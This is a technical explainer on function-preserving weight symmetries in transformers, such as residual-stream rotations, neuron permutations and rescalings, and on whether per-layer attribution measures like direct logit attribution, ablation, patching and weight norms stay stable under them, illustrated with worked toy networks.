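# Function-preserving weight symmetries in transformers and what they do to per-layer attributions

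## What does it mean to rewrite the weights without changing the function, and to credit a layer with an output?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input, and simple recipes convert one such setting into another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, often use the network's internals to calculate how much of an output came from each layer. This raises the question of whether a layer's share is determined by the function or depends on the particular weights that compute it.

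### The network in one notation

Take one token position at a time. The embedding matrix W_E holds a vector for each entry of the vocabulary, and looking up the current token gives a starting vector x_0. The network carries this vector forward as the residual stream. Each of K blocks normalises a copy of the stream, computes something from the copy, and adds the result back:

x_k = x_(k-1) + f_k(N_k(x_(k-1))), for k = 1, …, K

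logits = W_U N_f(x_K)

The vector that block k adds to the stream, w_k = f_k(N_k(x_(k-1))), is called the block's write. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary entry, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised final stream. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. This kind of transformer is called "pre-norm" because each block normalises its input, then adds its write to the unnormalised stream.

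Blocks come in two kinds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles each position separately, as f(z) = W_out σ(W_in z + b_in) + b_out, where σ acts on each hidden neuron individually. The simplest σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An attention block moves information between positions, so its f_k also depends on the streams of earlier tokens, though the notation omits this. Each head scores the query vector at the current position against the key vectors at the positions it can attend to, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, averages the value vectors using those weights, and maps the average back to the width of the stream. The block's write is the sum of its heads' outputs.

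The normalisers are RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm computes γ ⊙ x / ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the square root of the mean of the squared coordinates plus a small constant ε, γ is a learned gain, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by the standard deviation, applies the gain, and adds a learned bias β.

Unrolling the recurrence gives x_K = x_0 + w_1 + … + w_K. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this sum. In that account, the residual stream does no processing itself, and blocks pass information to each other by adding to it and reading from it. The sum also makes it tempting to credit each block with a share of the output.

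### Two meanings of "layer"

*CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) describes a plain MLP as a chain in which layer ℓ is a single weight matrix W_ℓ with its bias b_ℓ. Elhage and colleagues use "layer" for an attention or MLP unit with a skip connection around it, but when they say that GPT-3 has 96 layers, each layer is an attention unit plus an MLP unit. From here on, "layer" means a block, which is one attention or MLP unit, unless the text names a single matrix. By that count, GPT-3 has 192 blocks.

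Attributions can depend on whether a "layer" means a matrix or a block. An MLP block has two matrices inside one skip connection, and scale can be moved from W_in to W_out without changing the block's write on any input. This changes the scores of two layers if each matrix is scored separately, but changes none if blocks are scored by their writes.

### Rewrites and symmetries

Let θ be all the weights and F(θ; x) the logits on input x. A function-preserving rewrite replaces θ with some θ′ such that F(θ′; x) = F(θ; x) for every x. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to divide weight space into equivalence classes, one for each function.

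A symmetry must meet a stricter condition, because it has to preserve the function whatever the weights are. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define it as a group of transformations g with F(g·θ; x) = F(θ; x) for every g, every θ and every x. "Group" means that one can undo each transformation and chain any two. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections is a symmetry in this sense. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, call such rules universal and distinguish them from "accidental" equivalences, which exist only at particular weights. If a ReLU neuron never fires on any input, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two hidden neurons are identical, one can shift outgoing weight from one to the other as long as the total stays fixed. Both changes preserve the function of the particular network, but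 they are not symmetries of the architecture because they don't work for all weights.

The definition excludes some looser relations. Zhao and colleagues list transformations that preserve the loss but not the output, those that preserve the outputs on only one batch of data, and those that preserve only an average over a distribution. Their example of the last kind replaces a linear map W with WA⁻¹, where A leaves the mean input unchanged, so the average output stays the same even though individual outputs change.

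A rewrite must also keep the architecture unchanged. In a borderline case, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the stream by a different factor a_k after every block. Each block reads the stream through a normaliser that ignores scale, so the logits do not change. But the skip connection would have to multiply the old stream by a_k/a_(k-1), which a plain skip connection cannot do. The result is an equivalent network with a different architecture, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not count as a rewrite of the weights.

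### Three grades of identical output

The strictest grade is equal logits: in exact arithmetic, every entry of W_U N_f(x_K) agrees on every input.

Equal probabilities are a weaker condition than equal logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. For example, adding a vector g to every row of W_U shifts every logit on a given input by the same amount, g · N_f(x_K). This amount varies between inputs, but the probabilities stay the same on all of them. The change therefore has no effect on sampling text from the network, but it may have a large effect on an explanation of a single logit.

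The loosest grade is equality up to ε or rounding. RMSNorm's output is independent of the scale of its input only if ε is zero. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and the stream has a mean square of 1, shrinking the stream a hundredfold lowers the mean square to 10⁻⁴. ε is then a tenth of the mean square, and the normalised vector comes out about 4.7% too short. Scaling ε by the same factor as the mean square fixes this. Rounding error has no such fix, and it limits the precision of any comparison. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, summed the contributions of all components to a difference of two logits, which should match the model's own figure exactly. In Qwen3-4B, which they ran in the 16-bit format bfloat16, the mean mismatch was 0.045 nats (a nat is the natural-log unit of log-probability), probably because of the low precision. A shift of a few hundredths of a nat after a rewrite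 in that format is therefore not evidence that the function changed.

### Giving a block its share

Suppose a prompt should make the network prefer token A to token B. Let m be the margin, the logit of A minus the logit of B. Then m = u · N_f(x_K), where u is the row of W_U for A minus the row for B.

A network of two MLP blocks is enough to compare the measures by hand. Its stream has two coordinates, its normalisers are RMSNorm with gain 1 and ε = 0, and each block has one ReLU neuron and no biases.

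- The embedding is x_0 = (1, −1), whose root mean square is 1, so normalising changes nothing. Block 1 reads (p, q) and computes ReLU((p − q)/2) = 1. Its output weights are (6, 0), so w_1 = (6, 0).
- Now x_1 = (7, −1), with root mean square 5, and the normalised vector is (1.4, −0.2). Block 2 computes ReLU(15p + 15q) = 18. Its output weights are (0, 1), so w_2 = (0, 18).
- The final stream is x_2 = (7, 17), with root mean square 13. The row of W_U for A is (1, 1) and the row for B is (1, 0), hence u = (0, 1) and m = 17/13, about 1.31.

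**Direct logit attribution** takes each write through the final normaliser, with the scale ρ(x_K) held at the value it had, and through the unembedding:

DLA_k = (u ⊙ γ) · w_k / ρ(x_K)

The number is what the block's own write adds to the margin. Here the embedding gets −1/13, block 1 gets 0 and block 2 gets 18/13, which add up to exactly 17/13. (With LayerNorm, one also subtracts the mean of each write, and a term u · β remains that belongs to no block.) *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the network. Papers differ in how they treat the final normaliser. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) holds the root mean square fixed, as above, and in one worked case its total exceeds the true margin of 4.31 by 0.04. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026)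 ignores normalisation, which puts the shares on a different scale for every prompt.

The exact sum can mislead. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that contributions are not strictly separable, because the normaliser is nonlinear. Its ρ depends on every write. In the toy network, block 2 adds 18 to the coordinate that u reads and also raises the final scale from 5 to 13. Its share of 18/13 counts the gain at the new scale but leaves out how much the new scale shrinks the other contributions.

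The toy network also shows why it is better to attribute a margin than a single logit. Block 1 contributes 6/13 to the logit of A and 6/13 to the logit of B. Subtracting (1, 0) from both rows of W_U leaves all probabilities and margin shares unchanged, but reduces block 1's contribution to the logit of A to zero.

**Ablation** replaces a block's write and recomputes every later block. Let m[w_k ← a] be the margin when the vector a replaces block k's write. The score is m − m[w_k ← a], which is positive when the original write gives a larger margin than a does. Zero ablation sets a = 0 to measure the effect of deleting the write. Mean ablation sets a to the average write over a set of prompts to measure the effect of removing what is specific to this prompt. Resample ablation sets a to the write from another prompt drawn at random and averages the score over draws. This measures the effect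 of making the write independent of this prompt.

Computing the last two requires a second prompt for the toy network. Let this prompt have x_0 = (−1, 1), on which both neurons stay at zero, and let the two prompts be equally common. Zeroing block 1 on the first prompt lowers the margin by 2.31, more than its full value, because block 2 then outputs zero as well. Replacing w_1 with its mean, (3, 0), raises the margin by 0.06. This mean is half of block 1's usual write, but it still activates block 2 because the normaliser between the blocks restores most of the lost size.

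The gap between zero and mean ablation also appears outside toy examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, not necessarily its neutral state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why an ablation hurts: it deletes information about the input, and it may "spoof" later blocks by passing them a value that indicates a different input or matches no input they have seen. To isolate the first effect, they searched for the constant that does the least damage, which keeps spoofing as small as possible. On a task where GPT-2-small has to name the right person at the end of a sentence, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their argument, all the excess damage is spoofing, since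 the best constant carries no information about the prompt either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

A component's mean output depends on which inputs are averaged. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all the others, at the final position, with averages. When the averages came from natural text, the margin on one type of prompt fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats, and keeping a random set of heads instead gave a similar margin (−0.83). They could distinguish the named heads from random ones only when the averages came from matched prompts.

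**Activation patching** uses the same formula as resample ablation, but the experimenter chooses the other prompt, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect. The score is the part of the difference between the two prompts that passes through block k.

Patching and direct logit attribution can disagree sharply, because direct attribution credits the last component that wrote the answer, while patching credits the source. Gao and Gao studied prompts that teach a made-up labelling by example. When they switched the correct answer, the margin swung by 1.33 nats. The heads that look up the label (the "readers", in layers 21–29) directly contributed 0.36 nats, and attention in the last six layers contributed 1.12. In a separate experiment on shorter prompts, patching the outputs of just twenty readers produced 1.08 of a swing of 1.80. Block 1 of the toy network is an extreme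 case, with a direct share of zero and the largest ablation effect.

**Gradient times activation** is w_k · ∂m/∂w_k, with the derivative running through all later blocks. It gives the rate at which the margin grows as the write is scaled up slightly. The result can differ in sign from zero ablation. Block 1 scores −0.13, although deleting its write lowers the margin by 2.31, and block 2 scores 0.20. This is partly due to the final normaliser. Stretching the whole final stream changes no logit, so the gradient has no component along the stream. If we count only the direct path to the output, the embedding and the two blocks score −0.04, −0.16 and 0.20, which sum to zero, whereas direct logit attribution sums to the margin. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, found that the component along the stream is 32–44% of the readout direction, so the choice between the two methods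 matters. Li and Janson also object that gradients are local. Blocks can take large steps; in the *READ* model, the median block displaces the stream by 23.8% of its length.

**Weight norms** are the crudest of the measures. A block's weight norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it measures the size of the weights without using any prompt or output.

| Measure | Score for block k | Block 1 | Block 2 |
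|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | (u ⊙ γ) · w_k / ρ(x_K) | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| Zero ablation | m − m[w_k ← 0] | 2.31 | 1.51 |
| Mean ablation | m − m[w_k ← mean write] | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Resample ablation | m − average of m[w_k ← write on a random prompt] | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching | m − m[w_k ← write on a chosen prompt] | 2.31 | 1.51 |
| Gradient times activation | w_k · ∂m/∂w_k | −0.13 | 0.20 |
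| Weight norm | √(sum of squared weights) | 6.04 | 21.24 |

Patching matches zero ablation here only because both blocks write zero on the second prompt. The rows rank the blocks differently even though the weights haven't changed, so disagreement between two measures is a separate problem from a single measure changing when the weights are rewritten without changing the function.

### The test

To test a measure for instability, we apply an exact rewrite to a network, recompute the measure on the same inputs, and check whether each block's value stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) audits gradient-based measurements this way, and *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to measures of internal representations. The latter cites a 2017 result in which a function-preserving rescaling changed a diagnostic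 quantity without changing generalisation. The test also applies to relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

Suppose we divide the input weights of block 1 in the toy network by ten and multiply its output weights by ten. Block 1 still writes the same output on every input, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Six rows of the table keep their values, but the weight norm of block 1 rises from 6.04 to 60.00, which reverses the ranking of the two blocks by weight norm.

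How to interpret a change in a layer's attribution depends on what happened to the writes. In this example no write changed, so the measure is at fault, at least as a measure of which block produced the output. If a constant vector moves from one block's bias to another's, and everything in between is adjusted to compensate, the writes change only by a constant. There may be no fact about which block supplies that constant, so one can only agree on a convention and state it. If a part of the write that varies with the input now comes from a different block, a computation has moved, and a measure that did not change would be suspect.

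Passing a rewrite test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a single rewrite can show that a measure depends on the choice of weights, but showing that it does not would require testing every function-preserving rewrite, and no complete list exists. Kozyra and Bronstein state that they do not claim their catalogue of symmetries is exhaustive, and Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" equivalences in ReLU networks that neither permutation nor rescaling accounts for. Stability also does not make an explanation unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated candidate explanations of very small MLPs and found that, for one network with fixed weights, several circuits reproduced its behaviour without error.

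Ablation and patching need extra care because a rewrite guarantees equal outputs only when the network runs without intervention. Setting a write to zero creates a new network, so two networks that agreed on every input may disagree after the intervention.

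## Does rotating the residual stream move anything between layers?

One rewrite rotates the residual stream by the same matrix at every point in the network and adjusts every weight matrix that reads or writes the stream to match. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that this leaves the output unchanged, and used the result to shrink language models. The rotation doesn't change any block's share of the output either. A rotation that differs from block to block can change the apparent shares a great deal, but an ordinary transformer has no place to apply one.

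### Why the output stays the same

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Q rotates a vector, possibly with a reflection, and keeps its length, because |Qx|² = xᵀQᵀQx = |x|². RMSNorm without its gain computes N(x) = x/ρ(x), and ρ(x) depends on x only through its length. So ρ(Qx) = ρ(x), and

N(Qx) = Qx / ρ(Qx) = Q N(x).

A rotation does not change a vector's mean square, so rotating before the normaliser gives the same vector as rotating after it. This still holds with the constant ε, which RMSNorm adds to the mean square.

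A gain, however, multiplies each coordinate by a separate number, which commutes with Q only if Q never mixes coordinates that have different gains. Folding the gains into the readers first (a later section covers folding) removes this restriction, so all gains are 1 from here on. The weights then change as follows.

| Weight | What it does | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | Supply the starting vector | Each vector e becomes Qe |
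| MLP input matrix W_in | Reads the stream | W_in Qᵀ |
| Query, key and value matrices | Read the stream | W Qᵀ |
| MLP and attention output matrices | Write to the stream | Q W |
| Output biases | Write to the stream | Q b |
| Biases on neurons, queries, keys and values | Act inside a block | Unchanged |
| Unembedding W_U | Reads the final stream | W_U Qᵀ |

Some models use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. They can keep doing so, because both uses call for the same change.

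The proof in *SliceGPT* follows an algorithm that adds each block's output to the stream and then normalises the sum, so the skip connection carries a normalised vector. In a pre-norm transformer it carries the unnormalised stream. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on training methods, restate the theorem for the pre-norm case. The proof shows by induction that every state of the new network is the old state rotated, x′_k = Qx_k:

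1. The new embeddings give x′_0 = Qx_0.
2. Suppose x′_(k-1) = Qx_(k-1). Block k reads N(Qx_(k-1)) = Q N(x_(k-1)). An MLP block multiplies this by W_in Qᵀ, and QᵀQ cancels, so every hidden neuron takes its old value. In an attention block, the queries, keys and values at every position keep their old values, and so do the attention weights.
3. The new output weights turn the old write w_k into Qw_k. The skip connection adds it to the stream, giving x′_k = Qx_(k-1) + Qw_k = Qx_k.
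4. At the end, W_U Qᵀ N(Qx_K) = W_U N(x_K), so every logit is the same.

This is the strictest grade of equality, and it holds for all weight values, so the rotation is a symmetry. The only other invertible matrices that work are rotations multiplied by a constant, with ε rescaled to match. The rest fail at the normaliser because they stretch some vectors more than others, which changes ρ by a factor that depends on the input.

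### LayerNorm and the count of redundant parameters

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with this step only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. For example, in two dimensions, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and a 90-degree rotation turns that into (1, 1). If we rotate first, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1). No adjustment to Q can fix this, since LayerNorm without gain and bias can never output (1, 1). Reordering the coordinates of the stream is always allowed, because it leaves the all-ones vector unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the restriction by converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm before they rotate.

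Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the restriction. They applied a shared rotation to a small transformer with random weights and about a million parameters, and recorded the largest change in its next-token probabilities. The change was essentially zero with RMSNorm and very small with LayerNorm. The LayerNorm result may understate the problem for trained networks, because in a wide network with random weights the mean of the stream's coordinates is usually close to zero, so LayerNorm does almost the same thing as RMSNorm.

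Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counted how many parameters these symmetries make redundant. ("Gauge invariance" is the physicists' term for a redundancy in a mathematical description.) Rotations of n dimensions have n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, and fixing the all-ones direction leaves n = d − 1, where d is the width of the stream. He adds two symmetries inside each attention head. One can insert an invertible matrix between the queries and the keys, or between the values and the output matrix, and cancel it on the other side. With L attention–MLP pairs, H heads in each and a head width of h, the total is

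2LHh² + (d − 1)(d − 2)/2.

His derivation passes over the gain and bias of each LayerNorm, which have to be folded away first. Putting the dimensions of the three models he lists into the formula reproduces his table:

| Model | L, H, h, d | From the heads | From the rotation | Total | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12, 12, 64, 768 | 1,179,648 | 293,761 | 1,473,409 | 1.3% |
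| GPT-2 XL | 48, 25, 64, 1600 | 9,830,400 | 1,277,601 | 11,108,001 | 0.7% |
| LLaMA 65B | 80, 64, 128, 8192 | 167,772,160 | 33,542,145 | 201,314,305 | 0.3% |

The arithmetic is right, but the formula does not fit LLaMA. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which allows all rotations and adds 8,191 redundant parameters. More importantly, LLaMA encodes position by rotating each query and key by angles that depend on the token's place in the sequence. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) point out in *QuaRot*, a paper on storing models in fewer bits, that this step prevents them from fusing a rotation into the query and key matrices. Only matrices that commute with the position rotations remain, so each head has h free parameters on the query–key side instead of h². The total for LLaMA falls from 201 million to about 118 million.

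The changes inside a head never alter what the attention block writes to the residual stream, so they cannot affect a score based on writes. Rotating the stream, however, changes every write in the network.

### One rotation for the whole network

Direct logit attribution gives block k the share u · w_k / ρ(x_K), where u is the difference between two rows of W_U. After the rotation, the write is Qw_k, the reading vector is Qu, and the scale is the same. The new share is

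(Qu) · (Qw_k) / ρ(Qx_K) = uᵀQᵀQw_k / ρ(x_K) = u · w_k / ρ(x_K).

The length of the write does not change either, since |Qw_k| = |w_k|.

For example, a network could have starting vector x_0 = (1, 0), writes w_1 = (0, 1) and w_2 = (2, 0), and reading vector u = (1, 1). Without the common factor 1/ρ, the shares of the embedding and the two blocks are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. A 90-degree rotation sends (a, b) to (−b, a).

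| | Original vector | Share | Rotated vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading vector | (1, 1) | | (−1, 1) | |
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Block 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Block 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The rotation changes every vector but leaves each layer's share of the attribution the same. The contribution of block 1's write to a neuron's input in block 2 is also unchanged. It is the dot product of the write and the neuron's input weights, and both rotate together, so the rotations cancel.

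The other measures from the first section also keep their values. Gradients rotate along with the stream, and multiplying by an orthogonal matrix does not change the sum of squared weights. Ablation and patching give the same scores if you rotate the replacement vector too. The only danger is mixing the two networks, because an average write saved from the original points in the wrong direction when inserted into the rotated copy.

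### A different rotation for each block

Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to rotate the stream so that its least important directions lined up with single coordinates, which they could then delete. They first planned to use one rotation for the whole network, but found that the signals at different blocks were "not aligned". A rotation that suited one block did not suit the next, so they gave each block its own.

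The skip connection stands in the way. Suppose that the state after block k should be Q_k x_k, with a different Q_k for each k. A plain skip connection copies Q_(k-1) x_(k-1) forward unchanged, so block k would have to write

Q_k x_k − Q_(k-1) x_(k-1) = Q_k w_k + (Q_k − Q_(k-1)) x_(k-1).

The first term is the block's original output in the new coordinates, which the output weights can produce. The second is a correction to everything already in the stream, and it doubles if x_(k-1) doubles. But block k receives only the normalised stream, which stays the same when x_(k-1) doubles (taking ε as zero), so no general rule for changing the weights can make the block produce a correction of the right size. The correction is zero only if Q_k and Q_(k-1) have the same effect on every state that reaches the block.

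Ashkboos and colleagues therefore insert a matrix into the skip connection to convert the state from one block's coordinates to the next block's. This matrix is Q_k Q_(k-1)ᵀ for column vectors, or Q_(ℓ-1)ᵀQ_ℓ in *SliceGPT*, which writes vectors as rows. They cannot absorb it into existing weights, so every block needs an extra matrix multiplication. Adding it changes the architecture, not just the weights. Van Nierop makes the same extension and describes the ordinary skip connection as a choice of gauge that forces all blocks to share coordinates. By his count, the extra matrices add exactly as many redundancies as parameters.

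The numerical example shows what happens to the shares. Its stored states are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). Suppose we rotate only the middle one by 90 degrees, to (−1, 1), and insert matrices in the skip connections that rotate the stream before this point and turn it back afterwards. The final state and the logits are unchanged. Now suppose an analyst works out each block's contribution by subtracting consecutive states:

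| | Plain network | Middle state rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stored states | (1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1) | (1, 0), (−1, 1), (3, 1) |
| Difference across block 1 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Difference across block 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Shares of embedding, block 1, block 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, −1, 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Block 1 now seems to reduce the output, and block 2 seems to supply all of it. Checking the total does not expose the error, because the middle state is added in one difference and subtracted in the other, so it cancels regardless of its value. Rotating by an angle φ gives block 1 a share of 2 cos φ − 1, which ranges from −3 to 1, and block 2 makes up the rest.

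No computation has moved. Block 1 still produces its old write, which is (−1, 0) in the rotated coordinates. The difference between states also includes (−1, 1), the change the skip matrix made to x_0. The correct method carries each write through all the later skip matrices before applying the reading vector. The matrix around block 2 turns (−1, 0) back into (0, 1), so block 1's share is 1 again. In general, the later skip matrices multiply out to Q_K Q_kᵀ, which turns the write Q_k w_k into Q_K w_k, the old write in the coordinates of the final state.

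The same problem affects logit-lens readings. In the example, the reading vector gives 1, 2 and 4 on the three states of the plain network, and 1, 0 and 4 on the modified one. The lens requires the intermediate and final states to be in the same coordinates. In an ordinary transformer the plain skip connection guarantees this, and a shared rotation doesn't change any lens reading, because W_U rotates too. In a model with per-block rotations, the lens is valid only after those rotations are undone.

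This guarantee does not mean that a network keeps the same kind of information in the same directions at every depth. The misalignment that Ashkboos and colleagues found suggests that the directions carrying most of the signal change between layers. An intermediate state can also hold information that a later block reads but W_U does not, so a low lens reading does not show that the information is missing. In the toy network from the first section, for example, the lens shows no contribution from block 1, although block 2 depends on what block 1 writes.

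Gong and colleagues argue that the skip matrices would be unnecessary if each block's write were much larger than the stream it joins, because the old state would then hardly matter and neighbouring layers could use different rotations. Most transformers don't seem to meet this condition. In the *READ* video model, for instance, the typical write was much smaller than the stream. When Gong and colleagues gave each weight matrix in the random network described above its own rotation, the output probabilities shifted significantly.

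They still found a use for separate rotations in training. Their optimiser, ARO, computes each weight update in a rotated coordinate system. They trained two small language models, NanoGPT (about 130 million parameters) and NanoChat, and compared ways of sharing the rotation:

| Rotations used for the updates | Validation loss, NanoGPT | Validation loss, NanoChat |
|---|---|---|
| One per weight matrix | 3.150 | 3.132 |
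| One for the whole network | 3.158 | 3.126 |
| A linked chain, one per layer | 3.148 | 3.116 |

The linked chain did best, although only the single shared rotation matches the exact symmetry. The rotations here only determine the direction of a training step, which is supposed to change the function, so this result isn't evidence that layers can have separate coordinates. The margins are also small, and Gong and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

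Pruning remains the main use of per-block rotations. *SliceGPT* collects the states that reach each block on sample text and rotates their principal directions (perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the signal they account for) onto the coordinate axes. It then deletes the last coordinates. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates from LLaMA-2 70B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.32 to 4.60. This error comes from the deletion, since the rotation alone preserves the model's function. The method is also sensitive to numerical precision. With a smaller text sample, computing the directions in single instead of double precision raised the pruned model's perplexity from 4.89 to 7.01.

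*Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) keeps the skip matrices but changes how to choose what to delete. *SliceGPT* minimises the signal lost at each layer, while the new method also estimates how sensitive the final output is to each direction. Removing 30% of the coordinates of Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity from 11.76 to 30.14 with this method, compared with 57.17 under the *SliceGPT* criterion. A direction can therefore carry a lot of signal and matter little to the output, or the reverse. Likewise, the length of a block's write is not necessarily a good measure of how much the block contributes, even though shared rotations leave it unchanged.

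### What a shared rotation does change

A rotation can change any measurement that depends on individual coordinates. Suppose one block writes (3, 0) and another writes (2, 2), and we measure the size of a write by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. The first block scores 3 and the second scores 4. A 45-degree rotation turns the writes into (2.12, 2.12) and (0, 2.83), so the scores become 4.24 and 2.83, and the ranking reverses. The ordinary lengths of the writes, 3 and 2.83, stay the same. Rotation can also change the largest coordinate of a write, the number of coordinates near zero and the variance of a given coordinate.

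*QuaRot* relies on this instability. Trained language models often have a few stream coordinates with values far larger than the rest, called outlier dimensions. These make it hard to store activations in 4 bits, because a scale coarse enough for the outliers rounds most other values to zero. *QuaRot* rotates the stream by a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The rotation spreads each coordinate's value evenly over all coordinates. In four dimensions, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length and no outlier. At the input to the MLP in the tenth layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the rotation removes the outliers, and the model's output stays the same until values are rounded. With further rotations inside the blocks, the 4-bit version of this model has a perplexity of 6.10, against 5.47 at full precision.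 With SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, the 4-bit model has a perplexity of 83.12.

Trained networks have outliers in particular coordinates, which is odd if coordinates make no difference to the function. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed these outliers to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. They also tested layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as possible causes, and confidently ruled both out.

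Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, which does not commute with rotation. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam's first step has length 1. If we rotate the network by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam scales both coordinates up to 1, so the step has length 1.41. Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so a rotated network takes a rotated step and remains a rotated copy throughout training. We would therefore expect no outlier coordinates without Adam. A forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reports a test on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. The model developed outlier coordinates with Adam, but its residual stream had no privileged coordinates with stochastic gradient descent. The model is tiny, and another post, *Content Based Privilege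 Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah stopped short of calling Adam the full explanation.

Outlier dimensions are therefore real features of the trained weights and reflect something about training, but the function the model computes does not determine them. A claim such as "block 4 writes mainly to coordinate 138" stops being true when the weights are rotated. The claim can be repaired by naming a direction instead of a coordinate. If block 4 writes mainly along a vector v in the original model, it writes mainly along Qv in a copy rotated by Q.

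If we compared two rotated copies of one network coordinate by coordinate, they would look different at every layer. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) correct for this by estimating one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream, chosen to bring one model's stream-facing weights as close as possible to the other's. They also match neurons and attention heads. After this alignment, they could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss. Reordering neurons and heads alone often leaves a loss barrier between such models.

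## Do neuron permutations and positive rescalings change which layer gets the credit?

Reordering neurons or attention heads, as Theus and colleagues did, and rescaling a neuron's input and output weights both change weights within a single block. What the block writes to the residual stream stays the same on every input, so these changes cannot move credit between blocks in any measure based on those writes. Measures based on a single weight matrix or a single neuron's activation are less reliable because rescaling can change their values, although reordering only changes their labels.

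### Reordering neurons and heads

An MLP block's write is a sum with one term per neuron, plus a bias:

f(z) = a_1 σ(w_1 · z + b_1) + … + a_n σ(w_n · z + b_n) + b_out

Here w_j is the vector of input weights of neuron j (row j of W_in), b_j is its bias, and a_j is the vector of its output weights (column j of W_out). The order of the terms does not affect their sum, so moving each neuron's w_j, b_j and a_j together to a new position does not change the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) presents this for one hidden layer, and Kozyra and Bronstein note that it holds for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

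An attention block adds up its heads' outputs, so the same argument applies to reordering heads. Zhao and colleagues state that each head's query, key and value matrices must move together with its slice of the output matrix. Some models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Heads can then swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap places, but a head cannot move to another group.

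A permutation may move neuron 7 of a block to position 12 in the same block. The neuron's weights, its activation on every input and its effect on the output stay the same, so a list of scores by neuron contains the same numbers in a different order.

No permutation symmetry exchanges neurons between blocks. Dayan and colleagues define the permutation group of a plain MLP as a product with one factor for each hidden layer, so each neuron stays in its own layer. In a transformer, exchanging neurons between blocks generally changes the function because each block reads a different stream. For example, suppose we swap the two neurons of the toy network from the first section. Block 1 now computes ReLU(15p + 15q) on (1, −1), which is 0, so it writes nothing. Block 2 then reads (1, −1) instead of (1.4, −0.2), computes ReLU((p − q)/2) = 1 and writes (6, 0). The final stream is (7, −1), and the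 margin falls from 1.31 to −0.20. A later section covers special weights that do allow exchanges between blocks.

The function an attention block computes nearly determines what each head contributes. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) describe each head by the product of its query and key matrices, which determines where the head attends, and the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what it writes. They proved that if two attention modules give the same output for every input, their heads have the same pairs of products, possibly in a different order. The proof requires the products to have full rank and no two heads in a module to have the same query–key product, conditions that hold for almost all weights.

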